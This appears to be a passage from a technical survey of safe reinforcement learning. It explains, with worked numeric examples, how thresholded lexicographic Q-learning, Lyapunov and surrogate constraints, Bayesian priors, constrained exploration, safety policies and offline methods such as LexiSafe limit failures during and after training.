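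One consequence is that the agent can keep putting off its main task. *Solving MDPs with Thresholded Lexicographic Ordering Using Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan, 2022) demonstrates this with a three-by-three maze. The robot starts in the middle of the bottom row, and the goal is in the middle of the top row. In the middle row, the left and centre tiles are bad and the right tile is harmless. The first criterion is to reach the goal, and the second is to avoid bad tiles, each of which carries a penalty of 5. Because reaching the goal comes first, an action passes if its value is at or above the threshold. The designer wants the robot to go round the bad tiles by moving right, up, up and left.

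Suppose the goal is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. On the first criterion, moving up from the start is worth 0.9, because the robot can reach the goal on its second move. Moving right is worth 0.9³ = 0.729, because the robot reaches the goal on its fourth. Driving down into the outer wall leaves the robot where it is, but this move is worth 0.9² = 0.81, because its value in the table is calculated as if the robot then heads straight for the goal and reaches it on its third move.

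No single threshold produces the route that the designer wants:

| Threshold | Result |
|---|---|
| Above 0.81 | The robot goes straight up, over the bad tile |
| Above 0.729 and up to 0.81 | The robot drives into the wall forever |
| 0.729 or below | The robot may go round, but has no reason to enter the goal |

With a threshold of 0.8, moving up and driving into the wall both pass. Driving into the wall avoids the bad tile, so it ranks higher on the second criterion. The robot therefore stays in place and makes the same choice again. At each step, the table's value for driving into the wall is calculated as though the robot would set off on the next move, but it never does.

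With a threshold of 0.7, moving right also passes. But when the robot is beside the goal, entering it has a value of 1 and driving into the wall has a value of 0.9, so both moves pass. Neither touches a bad tile, so the robot enters the goal only if its tie-breaking rule chooses that move.

A tolerance doesn't solve the problem. It must be at least 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171 to permit the detour at the start, but below 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 to make the robot enter the goal instead of driving into the wall. Tercan and Prabhu show that both conditions can hold only if the discount factor is below about 0.62, but designers usually choose one close to 1.

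In a taller maze, two rows contain bad tiles with a penalty of 5, and two contain milder ones with a penalty of 4. Avoiding the tiles in any of these rows takes two extra moves, so a designer might reasonably want the robot to avoid only the worse tiles. The last row before the goal has the worse tiles, and avoiding them lowers the value on the first criterion by 0.171. The row before that has milder tiles, but avoiding them lowers the value by only about 0.139 because they are further from the goal. Any tolerance large enough to permit the last detour also permits the earlier one, so the robot avoids the milder tiles too.

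In these mazes, success comes first. If safety comes first instead and the robot is rewarded for reaching a goal, that reward gives it a reason to finish. Tercan and Prabhu cite an earlier experiment in which thresholded Q-learning worked because its second criterion rewarded finishing quickly. But the same false assumption can affect risk values. In the two-state example, the risk value of 0.82 for left was calculated as if the agent would go right afterwards, just as the value of driving into the wall is calculated as if the robot will then head for the goal.

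Tercan and Prabhu tried the obvious correction, which is to update the first table with the action that the agent would actually choose next. They found that this fixed the endless delay but made learning unstable. Suppose the threshold is 0.85 and the robot beside the goal currently plans to enter it. Driving into the wall then has a value of 0.9, which is above the threshold, so the robot may choose it. But if it plans to drive into the wall again, the value falls to 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81, which is below the threshold. The robot goes back to entering the goal, the value of driving into the wall returns to 0.9, and the cycle repeats. This is the cycle that Lee and colleagues found, although nothing in the maze is random.

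Tercan and Prabhu suggest a small buffer around the threshold, so that the values can fluctuate without changing the policy. With this buffer, the quality of the policy depends on the table's starting values. They also tried learning from the actions the agent actually took during training, but the policy oscillated constantly. For the general problem, they recommend an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly.

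### Keeping track of what is left

Thresholds cause another problem when the first criterion is a total over the whole run, because the table's values include only future amounts. Tercan and Prabhu give the example of a driver who crosses a country on toll roads with a fixed budget. If the budget is 100 dollars, a driver who has spent 30 can afford a road that costs 60, but one who has spent 50 cannot. Both drivers share the same table entry if the state records only the current city.

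One solution is to record the remaining budget in the state, which turns the task into an ordinary one with a single reward. At the destination, the driver receives a reward for arriving if the money lasted, and otherwise a penalty proportional to the overspending. Standard convergence proofs apply, but the Q-table needs separate entries for every amount of money that might be left. Early in training, the driver may also learn to avoid arriving, because every journey it finishes ends in a penalty until it discovers how to stay within the budget.

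The proof that this version is equivalent to the original task compares individual journeys. If tolls varied at random, the agent would maximise an average, and a very pleasant destination could outweigh some chance of overspending. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, therefore use the remaining budget to calculate the probability of overspending. They require

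P(total discounted cost ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ,

where d is the budget and δ the acceptable probability of exceeding it. Their table has an entry for each state, remaining budget and time step, which holds the probability that a given policy will overspend from there. Each entry is the average of the entries that might come next, so a Bellman equation holds for these probabilities. When the transition probabilities are only estimates, the method uses the least favourable ones that are consistent with the data. With high probability, the result is at least as high as the true probability of overspending.

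This avoids the cycle because the test applies to a complete policy, including everything the agent will do later. In the two-state example with a threshold of 0.85, always going left would fail with a risk of 0.89, and always going right would pass with a risk of 0.59. The policies that Lu and Yi consider can also depend on the time step. One such policy goes left on the first move and right on every later one. Its actual risk is 0.82, so it would also pass, and it would earn more reward than always going right.

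The method still needs a planner that can find a good policy among those that pass. Lu and Yi assume such a planner exists but don't claim it would be fast. They prove how much data is enough and that no method could succeed with much less. Part of that amount grows with the inverse square of the safety margin, the gap between the limit and the violation probability of the policies used for comparison, so halving the margin quadruples that part. The method also samples every action in every state equally often, which a simulator allows but which would require a real robot to try its most dangerous actions as often as its safest.

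## Is the agent safe while it is still learning?

An agent that puts risk before reward can still act unsafely early in training, because its risk estimates are not yet accurate. Skalse and colleagues promise only that the final policy is safe. To limit failures during training as well, the agent needs information that doesn't come from its own accidents, such as a model of the environment, a cautious starting belief or a policy that is already safe.

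### An empty risk table

If every entry in the robot's risk table starts at 0, driving off the ledge looks as safe as driving inland. Both moves pass the risk filter, and the reward table is empty too, so the robot picks between them at random. It can drive off the ledge on its first move even without deliberate exploration.

Rare accidents take longer to show up in the table. The chance that the robot makes 30 moves along the ledge without slipping is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 per cent. If it does, the ledge moves still have a risk value of 0 and tie with the inland moves. The robot then takes the ledge because it brings more reward.

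The ordering helps after a fall, because later successes shrink the risk value of that move but never bring it to 0. If the tolerance is zero and the robot can always turn inland without risk, it will never choose that move again except when exploring at random. But each dangerous move has to cause a fall before its risk value rises. The risk update assumes that the robot will act as safely as possible from the next tile, so a fall on the third tile doesn't raise the risk value of moving along the ledge from the first.

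A positive tolerance weakens this protection. With a tolerance of 0.01, if the agent explores a move six times in a row and succeeds each time, the move's risk value falls from 0.5 to 0.008 and the move returns to the shortlist.

Starting every risk value at 1 can make things worse, even though it seems more cautious. If the robot first reaches the shelf along the ledge, the risk values of those moves start to fall, while the untried inland moves stay at 1. The robot then chooses the ledge because its estimated risk is lower, until random exploration takes it inland all the way to the shelf.

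Random exploration ignores the risk table, however accurate it is. Exploring only among actions that pass the risk filter would stop the agent from repeating known mistakes, but the agent would never retry an action that the filter rejected because of a bad early estimate. The convergence theorem requires the agent to try every action infinitely often. The restriction also would not protect against an untried action whose risk value is still 0.

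### Deciding what is safe before training

If the transition probabilities are known, a planner can work out which actions are safe before the agent starts pursuing reward. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) describes two earlier methods of this kind. Each replaces the limit on total risk with a stricter rule, called a surrogate constraint, that the agent can apply at each step.

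The simpler rule divides the risk limit by the largest possible number of moves. With a limit of 0.1 and at most ten moves, each move may have a risk of at most 0.01. A ledge move has a risk of 0.02, so it fails the test, even though the whole ledge route has a risk of 0.096 and would meet the original limit.

The other rule uses a lexicographic order. The appendix to *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines a surrogate value U for each state. For a policy that takes action a in state s, it satisfies

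U(s) = max{ω, c(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · U(s′)}.

Here ω is the risk limit, c(s) is 1 in an error state and 0 elsewhere, and a normal terminal state has a value of 0. U is never below either ω or the true risk, so if U equals ω in the starting state, the policy's true risk is at most ω. The planner first finds the lowest possible U, then maximises reward among the actions that achieve it.

This rule is very strict. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and the robot is on the last ledge tile before the shelf. The final move has a risk of 0.02, which the formula raises to 0.05. One tile earlier, the surrogate value is 0.02 + 0.98 · 0.05 = 0.069, which is above the limit, although the true risk of the two moves together is 0.0396. Any chance p of a fall before the final move, even one in a million, is enough to exclude a route, because p + (1 − p) · 0.05 is always more than 0.05.

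Chow and colleagues credit this method to Gábor and colleagues, who used a similar formula for their donkey. The amount of food the donkey gets, capped at what it needs to survive, has no simple update rule, so Gábor and colleagues applied the cap at every step. This can only underestimate the true amount, so a donkey that gets enough food by this measure does get enough. However, they warn that the approximation may lose the best solutions. The 2004 revision of their paper thanks Peter Geibel for finding a problem in the original treatment of constraints.

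Gábor and colleagues did not claim that their agents were safe during training. Their noughts-and-crosses player explored by playing, and they note that more exploration meant more lost games. Chow and colleagues do describe the surrogate methods as safe "even during training", because the planner uses the transition probabilities to determine which actions are permitted before it optimises reward. An agent that had to learn U by trial and error would again start with an empty table.

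Chow and colleagues tested both surrogates on a 25-by-25 grid, where the agent had to reach a destination without hitting more than a set number of obstacles on average. The agent moved in a random direction 5 per cent of the time. Both surrogates stayed within the limit, but their returns were close to those of the starting policy, which hit as few obstacles as possible.

### Spending spare risk gradually

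Chow and colleagues' own method is less strict. It starts from a policy that already meets the limit, calculates how much of the allowed risk that policy leaves unused, and spreads this over the expected number of moves. The agent may then change its choices as long as they use no more than this allowance at each state. The method is named after Lyapunov functions, which let engineers prove that a system stays stable by checking one step at a time.

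On the loading platform, the inland route has a risk of 0 and takes nine moves. With a limit of 0.05, the allowance is 0.05 / 9, or about 0.0056 per move. The robot could then choose the ledge for its first move about 29 per cent of the time. If it used the full allowance on later tiles too, its total risk would be about 0.008. The next round starts from this new policy and has 0.042 of unused risk to spread over the moves.

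Chow and colleagues prove that, if the values are exact and the first policy meets the limit, every later policy in the sequence does too. The proof covers only each policy's expected cost, so it doesn't rule out accidents in individual runs.

They also built versions for unknown environments, including one based on Q-learning, that use neural networks instead of exact calculations. To make the task harder, they started these agents from an unsafe random policy. They report that once an agent had found a safe policy, all its later policies were safe too. The method can therefore preserve safety, but it didn't prevent failures before that point, so a real robot would need to get a safe starting policy some other way.

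### Overestimating danger on purpose

An agent without a model can instead assume that unfamiliar actions are more dangerous than its data suggest. One way is to train a neural network, called a safety critic, to estimate the probability of failure, and to raise its estimates for actions that past experience covers poorly.

Before each move, the agent can use the critic to estimate an action's risk and choose another action if the estimate is above a threshold. If an action has a true risk of 0.02 but an estimated risk of 0.07, a threshold of 0.05 would exclude it until the agent had more data.

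*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) describes MICE, a related method by Gao and colleagues. MICE stores unsafe states and adds an artificial cost around them, so that the critic overestimates the risk nearby. But if the agent can learn about unsafe states only by entering them, this does not prevent its first accidents.

### Starting from a belief about the environment

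*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) uses explicit beliefs instead of a pessimistic network. For each action in each state, the agent keeps a count for every possible outcome. The designer sets the starting counts, known as the prior, before training, and the agent adds 1 to the matching count after every move. The estimated probability of an outcome is its count divided by the total for that action in that state.

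Their main test is a grid of 20 by 20 squares with a narrow bridge to the goal. The agent can move in four directions or stay put. Its chosen action works 96 per cent of the time, and otherwise it slips in a random direction. They compared three priors:

- an uninformative prior, with a count of 1 for each of the five outcomes;
- a weak prior, with a count of 12 for the intended outcome and 1 for each of the others;
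- an accurate prior, with a count of 96 for the intended outcome and 1 for each of the others.

These priors put the probability of a slip in any particular wrong direction at 20, 6.25 and 1 per cent.

The agent can see which squares within two steps are unsafe. It uses its counts to estimate the probability of entering one of them within the next few steps, assuming that it acts as safely as it can after the current move. It also estimates how uncertain that figure is. It then calculates

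Φ = mean + √(variance · C / (1 − C)),

where C is the confidence it requires. If the mean and variance are right, the agent can be at least that confident that the risk is no higher than Φ. Take a move with one particular slip that would be fatal. At 90 per cent confidence, Φ is about 0.04 with the accurate prior and 0.24 with the weak one.

An action passes if its Φ is at or below a fixed limit. Among passing actions, the agent favours those with higher reward values. If none passes, it takes the action with the lowest expected risk. This rule is a thresholded lexicographic order with an allowance for uncertainty. The required confidence shrinks as the agent revisits a state, so in the long run only the expected risk determines whether an action passes.

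The agent's reward update still counts future actions that the filter would reject, the same flaw as in the earlier lane-changing experiment.

Mitta and colleagues trained ten agents with each setting and counted how often they reached the goal or entered an unsafe square:

| Prior | Limit | Episodes | Reached the goal | Entered an unsafe square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0.33 | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
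| Uninformative | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Weak | 0.33 | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 |
| Weak | 0.01 | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| Accurate | 0.01 | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Accurate | 0.0033 | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |
| Q-learning with a penalty | none | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |

In the remaining episodes, the agent ran out of time before reaching either outcome. Ordinary Q-learning entered an unsafe square in 66 per cent of its episodes. With the weak prior and the stricter limit, an agent did so in one episode in a thousand. Avoiding failure also sped up learning, because an agent that survives longer sees more of the grid.

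With the uninformative prior, the stricter limit raised the agent's failure rate from 11 to 28 per cent. When one neighbouring square is unsafe, the agent has to make 95 moves without slipping onto it before even its expected one-step risk falls to 1 per cent. Until then no action meets the limit, and the agent repeats whichever one it estimates to be least dangerous. Mitta and colleagues found that some agents stayed put once beside an unsafe square, came to no harm, rated staying as the safest action and kept doing it until they slipped.

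The accurate prior also led to more failures than the weak one at the same limit. With the accurate prior, the agent correctly estimated a 1 per cent chance of slipping into a neighbouring unsafe square, so it walked beside such squares. With the weak prior, it overestimated the danger and stayed one square further away. The agent with the accurate prior failed in 2.9 per cent of episodes, against a limit of 1 per cent. The limit applies to the risk over the next two steps at each decision, and these risks add up over an episode, as they do with a tolerance.

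Too much caution can also stop an agent from learning its task. When Mitta and colleagues added diagonal moves, agents with the weak prior and a limit of 0.01 reached the goal in 17.6 of 500 episodes and failed in 14.5. With a limit of 0.33, they reached the goal in 444.7 and failed in 38.9. The researchers accept this trade-off because an agent that avoids actions it believes are dangerous may never explore the whole environment.

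In a small version of Pacman, the agent had to collect two pieces of food without being caught by a ghost. It started with the uninformative prior and a limit of 0.33. The ghost caught it 77 times in 311 episodes when it looked two steps ahead, and 68 times in 275 when it looked three steps ahead. Q-learning with a penalty lost all 1,500 of its games. The first two failure rates are similar because Mitta and colleagues stopped training once the agent had won more than 75 per cent of its games overall. Looking three steps ahead, the agent reached that threshold with nine fewer losses, but they trained only one agent at each setting.

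The theory behind these risk estimates offers less protection than the formula for Φ suggests. The mean and variance are approximations, so the confidence level is approximate too. Mitta and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true risk if the agent tries every reachable action in every reachable state infinitely often, but their filter is designed to prevent the agent from doing that.

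### Keeping exploration within a budget

Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy while the agent follows another. This lets it use old data efficiently, but the learned policy can meet a risk limit that the agent breaks while exploring. Li and colleagues try to apply the same limit to both policies.

Their algorithm, COX-Q, is for continuous actions such as turning a steering wheel. It doesn't use a lexicographic order but adjusts a penalty weight during training. To explore, it takes the action that the current policy recommends and shifts it in the direction that promises the most extra reward. As long as the estimated total cost is within the limit, the size of this shift is at most

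(d − Q_c) / s,

where d is the cost limit, Q_c is the estimated cost of the recommended action and s is the rate at which the estimate rises along the shift. If the limit is 10, the estimate is 8 and the cost rises by 4 per unit, the agent can shift its action by at most half a unit.

If the estimated cost is already above the limit, COX-Q looks for a shift that lowers the cost without lowering the reward. In most of the experiments, it also reduces the maximum shift when costs in recent training runs have been too high. Several networks estimate the range of possible costs, and in some tasks the algorithm discards their lowest predictions to make underestimating the costs less likely.

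Li and colleagues acknowledge that COX-Q does not effectively control the cost incurred during training while its cost estimates are poor, especially at the beginning.

In simulated running tasks, a robot incurs a cost at every step on which it exceeds a speed limit. This feedback is immediate and frequent, and COX-Q kept training costs near or below the cost limit, particularly in the middle and late stages. In navigation tasks, where the agent only occasionally hits a hazard, the networks underestimated the cost early on and the agent exceeded its cost limit. Li and colleagues conclude that biased estimates, rather than the exploration rule, were the main obstacle in the navigation tasks. Serious accidents are usually rare, so these tasks are the better guide to how the method would handle them.

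They also tested COX-Q in a traffic simulator, with a car that had to overtake, cross an intersection and turn at a T-junction among other vehicles. The totals for the three tasks were as follows:

| Method | Collisions and off-road events in training | Collisions in 6,000 test runs | Test runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID | 14,179 | 709 | 0 |
| SACLag | 5,290 | 282 | 2 |
| CAL | 3,958 | 245 | 19 |
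| ORAC | 10,641 | 143 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 132 | 5 |

CPPOPID learns slowly because it learns only from its current policy's behaviour. ORAC explores optimistically, like COX-Q, but doesn't limit the cost of exploration. Adding this limit cut unsafe events in training by more than half and nearly eliminated time-outs. CAL, which uses cautious cost estimates without this kind of exploration, had the fewest unsafe events in training in all three tasks, but its final policy collided almost twice as often as COX-Q's.

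Even with COX-Q, the car had a collision or left the road about once every 330 training steps, not counting the first 5,120 steps of each task. Li and colleagues set the cost limit almost to zero in this test, so the car exceeded it throughout training. They trained each method only once per task. The results show that a better exploration rule can prevent thousands of simulated crashes, but a company couldn't train a real car this way.

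### Handing over to a safety policy

Some agents can learn to avoid danger before they learn their task. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) compares this to hiking. A hiker can explore unfamiliar ground with little risk because knowing how to keep one's balance helps almost everywhere.

The method first trains a safety policy in a simulator, solely to avoid danger. This policy then stays fixed while the agent learns a second policy for reaching goals. At each step, each policy proposes an action, and a switching rule determines which one the agent takes.

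The safety policy learns to return quickly to a set of safe states, such as those in which a drone is nearly level. Its networks predict a range of outcomes for each action, and the switching rule can use the average of a worst portion, such as the worst 10 per cent, instead of the overall average. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues found that one measure of danger was not enough. A state from which the drone can no longer recover is infinitely far from safety, but a neural network may give it a moderate value because its predictions are smooth. They therefore added a second estimate, based on how close the agent will come to failure. This estimate uses the worst moment ahead rather than a sum, so a long safe stretch can't offset a crash.

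The switching rule has separate thresholds for handing control to the safety policy and for handing it back. The first hand-over has to happen while the safety policy can still recover, because the method is for systems with no emergency stop. A drone, for example, falls if it does nothing, and no action can save it once it is tumbling too fast.

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone and on a cart that must balance a pole while moving to different positions. The agents learned to reach a substantial part of the goal space and made far fewer mistakes than agents trained in the usual way. The researchers do not prove that the method is safe, which they say would require strong assumptions about the environment and a nearly perfect safety policy.

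The approach trains a safety policy in a simulator and uses it to keep the agent safe while it learns in another setting. All the failures needed to train that policy happen in the simulator, where the agent can restart from any state. This works if the real machine behaves like the simulated one and the dangers are the same everywhere. Balancing a drone is much the same anywhere in an empty room. But a safety policy that had learned only to keep the drone level would not steer it away from a glass wall, and the loading-platform robot could not use a policy trained on a platform without a ledge.

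### Counting excess failures over the whole of training

A different kind of guarantee limits the total damage. Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, prove bounds on regret, which measures how much an agent loses by having to learn. For each objective i, the regret over K episodes is

Rᵢ(K) = Σ [Vᵢ(best policy) − Vᵢ(policy used in episode k)],

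where Vᵢ is the expected total reward for that objective in one episode and the best policy is the lexicographically optimal one.

Suppose safety is the first objective, and the agent earns a reward of 1 at the end of every episode without a failure. The value of a policy is then its probability of staying safe. Regret adds up the extra risk the agent took in each episode, so it equals the expected number of failures beyond those of the safest policy. If even the safest policy fails in 1 per cent of episodes, an agent that follows it for 10,000 episodes has about 100 failures and no regret.

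For the first objective, Xue and colleagues prove a bound that grows in proportion to

d · H² · √K,

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here H is the number of moves per episode and d is the number of features that describe a state and action. For an ordinary table, d is the number of states times the number of actions. Four times as many episodes allow only twice as many excess failures, so the average extra risk per episode shrinks towards zero.

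The result describes how learning scales, but the numbers are too large to predict the owner's repair costs. A platform with 30 tiles and four directions has d = 120, and with ten moves per episode the expression is 12,000 · √K. There can never be more excess failures than episodes, so the bound is uninformative until K exceeds 12,000², or 144 million.

Lower-ranked objectives have weaker bounds. These depend on λ, an upper limit on how much an agent can gain on one objective for each unit it gives up on those above it. In the three-action example, with rewards divided by 50 so they lie between 0 and 1, switching from a to b gains 0.18 in reward and adds 0.002 in risk. λ must therefore be at least 90, which makes the bound for reward at least 91 times as large as the bound for safety. The designer has to supply λ before training starts.

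All these bounds assume that the transition probabilities and rewards are linear in the chosen features, which is always true for a table. If the features are only approximately right, the bound gains a term proportional to K, so it no longer guarantees that the extra risk per episode will approach zero.

Prior knowledge also makes a large difference here. *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (2019) studies the one-step case, in which the agent repeatedly picks from a fixed set of options. Without prior information, the regret bound grows roughly as T^(2/3), where T is the number of choices, so a million choices would allow regret on the order of 10,000. But if the agent knows in advance the expected rewards of the best option, or values close to them, its total regret stays below a fixed number however long it learns. Knowing the achievable level of risk could therefore stop excess failures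 from piling up indefinitely.

A regret bound does not show how dangerous any one episode is. A total of 100 excess failures could come from an extra risk of 1 per cent in each of 10,000 episodes, or from 100 certain crashes at the start. Xue and colleagues' algorithm is closer to the second pattern because it tries uncertain actions before it compares them. With a table, the uncertainty of an action that the agent has tried n times is 1 / √(n + 1), and the algorithm takes any action whose uncertainty is above 1/2. It therefore tries each action from the starting tile three times. In the first twelve episodes, it would choose to drive the robot off the ledge on the first move three times, before it had ranked those moves by risk.

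## Can an agent learn without entering unsafe states?

An agent can avoid unsafe states while learning only if its knowledge of danger comes from something other than its own trial and error. In safe-support Q-learning, a policy that already avoids unsafe states gathers the data. In offline learning, the agent learns from recorded behaviour and takes no actions until training is over. LexiSafe is an offline method that puts safety before reward.

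### A careful policy gathers the data

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) uses two policies. The behaviour policy, π_b, controls the machine during training and has to stay within a set of safe states. The agent learns a second policy from the experience gathered under π_b, and this second policy should earn more reward.

The behaviour policy can perform poorly, but it has to vary its actions, or the agent would learn about only one route. On the loading platform, it could wander at random over the inland tiles. For a small task, a designer can write such a policy by hand. For a larger one, the designer can train a neural network to imitate an existing controller and add some randomness. The network can also imitate recorded safe runs, but an imperfect imitation might leave the safe set, so it never controls the machine, and the agent learns only from the recording.

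The method is safe during learning only if π_b stays in the safe set. Lim and colleagues call this assumption "primarily conceptual" and allow a small chance of unsafe visits in practice.

An agent also can't learn what is dangerous from safe data alone. If its risk table starts at 0, every entry stays at 0 because the error signal never appears. The reward values can also be misleading, since a neural network may assign a high value to an untried action based on similar ones.

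To counter this, the update favours actions that the behaviour policy is likely to take. The usual target, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), becomes

r + γ · μ · ln Σ π̃_b(a′ | s′) · exp(Q(s′, a′) / μ),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ and the weight μ is positive. As μ approaches 0, the part after γ approaches the ordinary maximum. As μ grows, it approaches the average value of the actions that the behaviour policy would take. The tilde marks a smoothed version of that policy:

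π̃_b(a | s) = (1 − η) · π_b(a | s) + η / (number of actions).

The formula gives the policy that maximizes expected reward value minus μ times the policy's KL divergence from π̃_b. The KL divergence is 0 if two policies are identical and large if one often takes actions that the other rarely takes. Smoothing keeps this penalty finite. Without it, the penalty would be infinite for any policy that took an action π_b never takes, which would rule out such actions completely.

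The agent first learns the reward values, then freezes them and derives a policy that picks each action with probability proportional to π̃_b(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / μ). If the actions are continuous, the agent estimates the normalizing sum from sampled actions and trains a second network to approximate this policy.

In the three-action example, suppose the behaviour policy picks a or b with equal probability and never picks c. With η = 0.03, the smoothed probabilities are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. The reward values of a and b are 1 and 10. The agent has never tried c, so the reward value of c might be the starting value of 0 or a network's estimate of 50.

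| Entry for c | μ | Value of the state | Chance that the final policy picks c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9.30 | about one in a million |
| 50 | 1 | 45.4 | almost certain |
| 0 | 20 | 5.95 | 0.7 per cent |
| 50 | 20 | 7.55 | 8.4 per cent |

With a small μ, one high guess outweighs the preference for familiar actions. A large μ reduces this effect but keeps the agent close to the behaviour policy, so it picks b only 56 per cent of the time in the last row.

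Lim and colleagues prove that the new equation for the reward values has exactly one solution, but they omit the proof that learning reaches it. The usual proof can't simply be reused, because the behaviour policy keeps the agent from trying every action.

### A frozen lake and a balancing pole

The first experiment uses FrozenLake, a 4-by-4 grid with holes in the ice. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing for falling into a hole. One behaviour policy, written by hand, favoured the best paths and never chose a move that led into a hole. Lim and colleagues trained both safe-support Q-learning and ordinary Q-learning on data from this policy. Both learned to reach the goal more often than the behaviour policy did. Safe-support Q-learning learned faster and its results varied less across five training runs, while ordinary Q-learning overvalued squares near the holes.

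In the second experiment, CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns 1 per step for up to 500 steps. The episode ends if the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees, and any tilt beyond 9 degrees counts as unsafe. The behaviour policies imitated a conventional feedback controller. When the agent could only push left or right, safe-support Q-learning reached the best possible performance, while most other algorithms failed or were unstable. Safe-support Q-learning also learned steadily when the agent could choose any force and the controller-based policy gathered new data.

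With continuous forces and only recorded data, however, it became too cautious and performed poorly. Lim and colleagues attribute this to imperfect imitation of the recorded behaviour. Some other algorithms did better by extrapolating beyond the data.

At most performance levels, the learned policies exceeded 9 degrees in a smaller share of episodes than those of the comparison algorithms. Some violations remained, which Lim and colleagues describe as small, so safe training data did not guarantee a safe final policy. None of the comparison algorithms estimated risk or had a safety limit, so the experiment can't show whether the method is safer than a risk-first learner.

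### Two phases of learning from a recording

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from recordings that may include unsafe behaviour, so the agent can learn to recognise danger without causing new accidents. Its cost is a running total of violations over an episode, so it can exceed 1, unlike risk.

LexiSafe builds on implicit Q-learning, which avoids evaluating actions that are missing from the recording. It trains a second network, V(s), to predict a value towards the upper end of the recorded actions' values in state s, and uses this in place of the usual maximum over next actions. Yang and colleagues used a setting of 0.7, which weights the training error by 0.7 when the estimate is too low and by 0.3 when it is too high. LexiSafe trains one pair of Q and V networks for reward and another for cost.

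The difference between the two is the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). In the first phase, the policy network learns to copy recorded actions, giving each one the weight

exp(−β_c · A_c(s, a)),

where A_c is the cost advantage and β_c sets how strongly cost matters. With β_c = 1, an action whose expected cost is 2 below V gets a weight of about 7.4, and one whose cost is 2 above gets 0.14. The network therefore mostly copies the safer actions.

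The second phase continues to train the same network, now with the weight

exp(β_r · A_r(s, a) − λ · A_c(s, a)).

Actions with a high reward advantage now count for more, and λ is a penalty on cost that keeps the network from forgetting the first phase. The algorithm raises λ when the estimated cost exceeds a budget κ and lowers it otherwise:

λ ← max{0, λ + ν · (estimated cost − κ)}.

Here ν is a step size. The cost estimate comes from a batch of recorded data, which may not reflect what the new policy would do. The two phases can run one after the other or alternate within each training step.

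Both phases also limit how far the policy may move from the recorded behaviour. The policy's KL divergence from the one that produced the data, averaged over the recorded states, must stay below a tolerance ε. Weighted copying helps keep the divergence low because it rewards the network only for actions in the recording. But the average doesn't cover states that are missing from the recording.

### A budget instead of a strict order

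Yang and colleagues call LexiSafe's hierarchy strict, but its second phase allows any policy whose expected cost is at most κ, even if a safer one exists. LexiSafe therefore uses an ordering with a threshold, and its second phase solves a constrained MDP. Minimising cost first gives the network a safe starting point but doesn't further restrict the final policy.

A second version, LexiSafe-MC, ranks several costs. It minimises the most important cost first, then minimises the next among policies that keep the first within its budget, and so on, optimising reward last. For example, a designer could rank crashes above speeding and speeding above progress along the road. Each cost has its own budget, so the agent can accept a few more crashes to reduce speeding as long as crashes stay within their budget.

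Yang and colleagues tested this version in a driving simulator, first with crashes ranked above speeding and then with the order reversed. In both cases, training first brought the higher-ranked cost under its budget, then the other cost, and then raised the reward. They compared it with implicit Q-learning on a weighted sum, fixing the weight on speeding at 1 and trying weights of 10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 on crashes. None of these settings gave a satisfactory policy. They used a single driving task and never raised the weight on speeding, so a better combination of weights may exist.

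### What the bounds cover

For the first phase, Yang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy's expected cost exceeds κ by at most an error that grows in proportion to

c_m · √(C · d · L) / ((1 − γ)² · √N),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here c_m is the largest cost of a single step, d and L are the numbers of parameters and layers in the network, and N is the number of recorded steps. A similar bound limits how far the second policy's reward falls short of the best. Halving either error takes four times as much data, and ranking more costs increases the amount needed for safety in proportion to the number of phases.

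The remaining term, C, measures coverage. The learned policy may visit each state-action pair at most C times as often as the recorded policy did. If a robot would spend 10 per cent of its time in a corridor that fills 0.1 per cent of the recording, C must be at least 100, which makes the bound ten times as large. If the corridor never appears in the recording, no finite C is large enough and the bound doesn't apply.

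As with the regret bound in the previous section, the numbers are too large to be directly useful. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.995, so dividing by (1 − γ)² multiplies the expression by 40,000. Even if c_m and C are 1 and d · L is only 10,000, reducing the expression to 10 requires 160 billion recorded steps.

The two results also don't limit the cost of the final policy, because the cost bound applies to the policy from the first phase and the bound on the second phase's policy covers only reward. Yang and colleagues assume that the network stays safe while it learns to earn more reward, which they write "should empirically hold".

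### Results on recorded data

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard test, DSRL, which contains more than 75,000 recorded runs from 38 simulated tasks. The recordings include many violations because they come from agents trained online under a range of cost limits. An offline agent trained on these recordings has no accidents during training, but it learns about danger from the accidents of the agents that were recorded.

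DSRL scales reward so that 0 and 1 are roughly the worst and best recorded results. It divides cost by the limit, so a policy counts as safe if its average normalized cost is below 1. The usual limits are generous. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives them as 20, 40 and 80 per episode for Safety Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two simulators.

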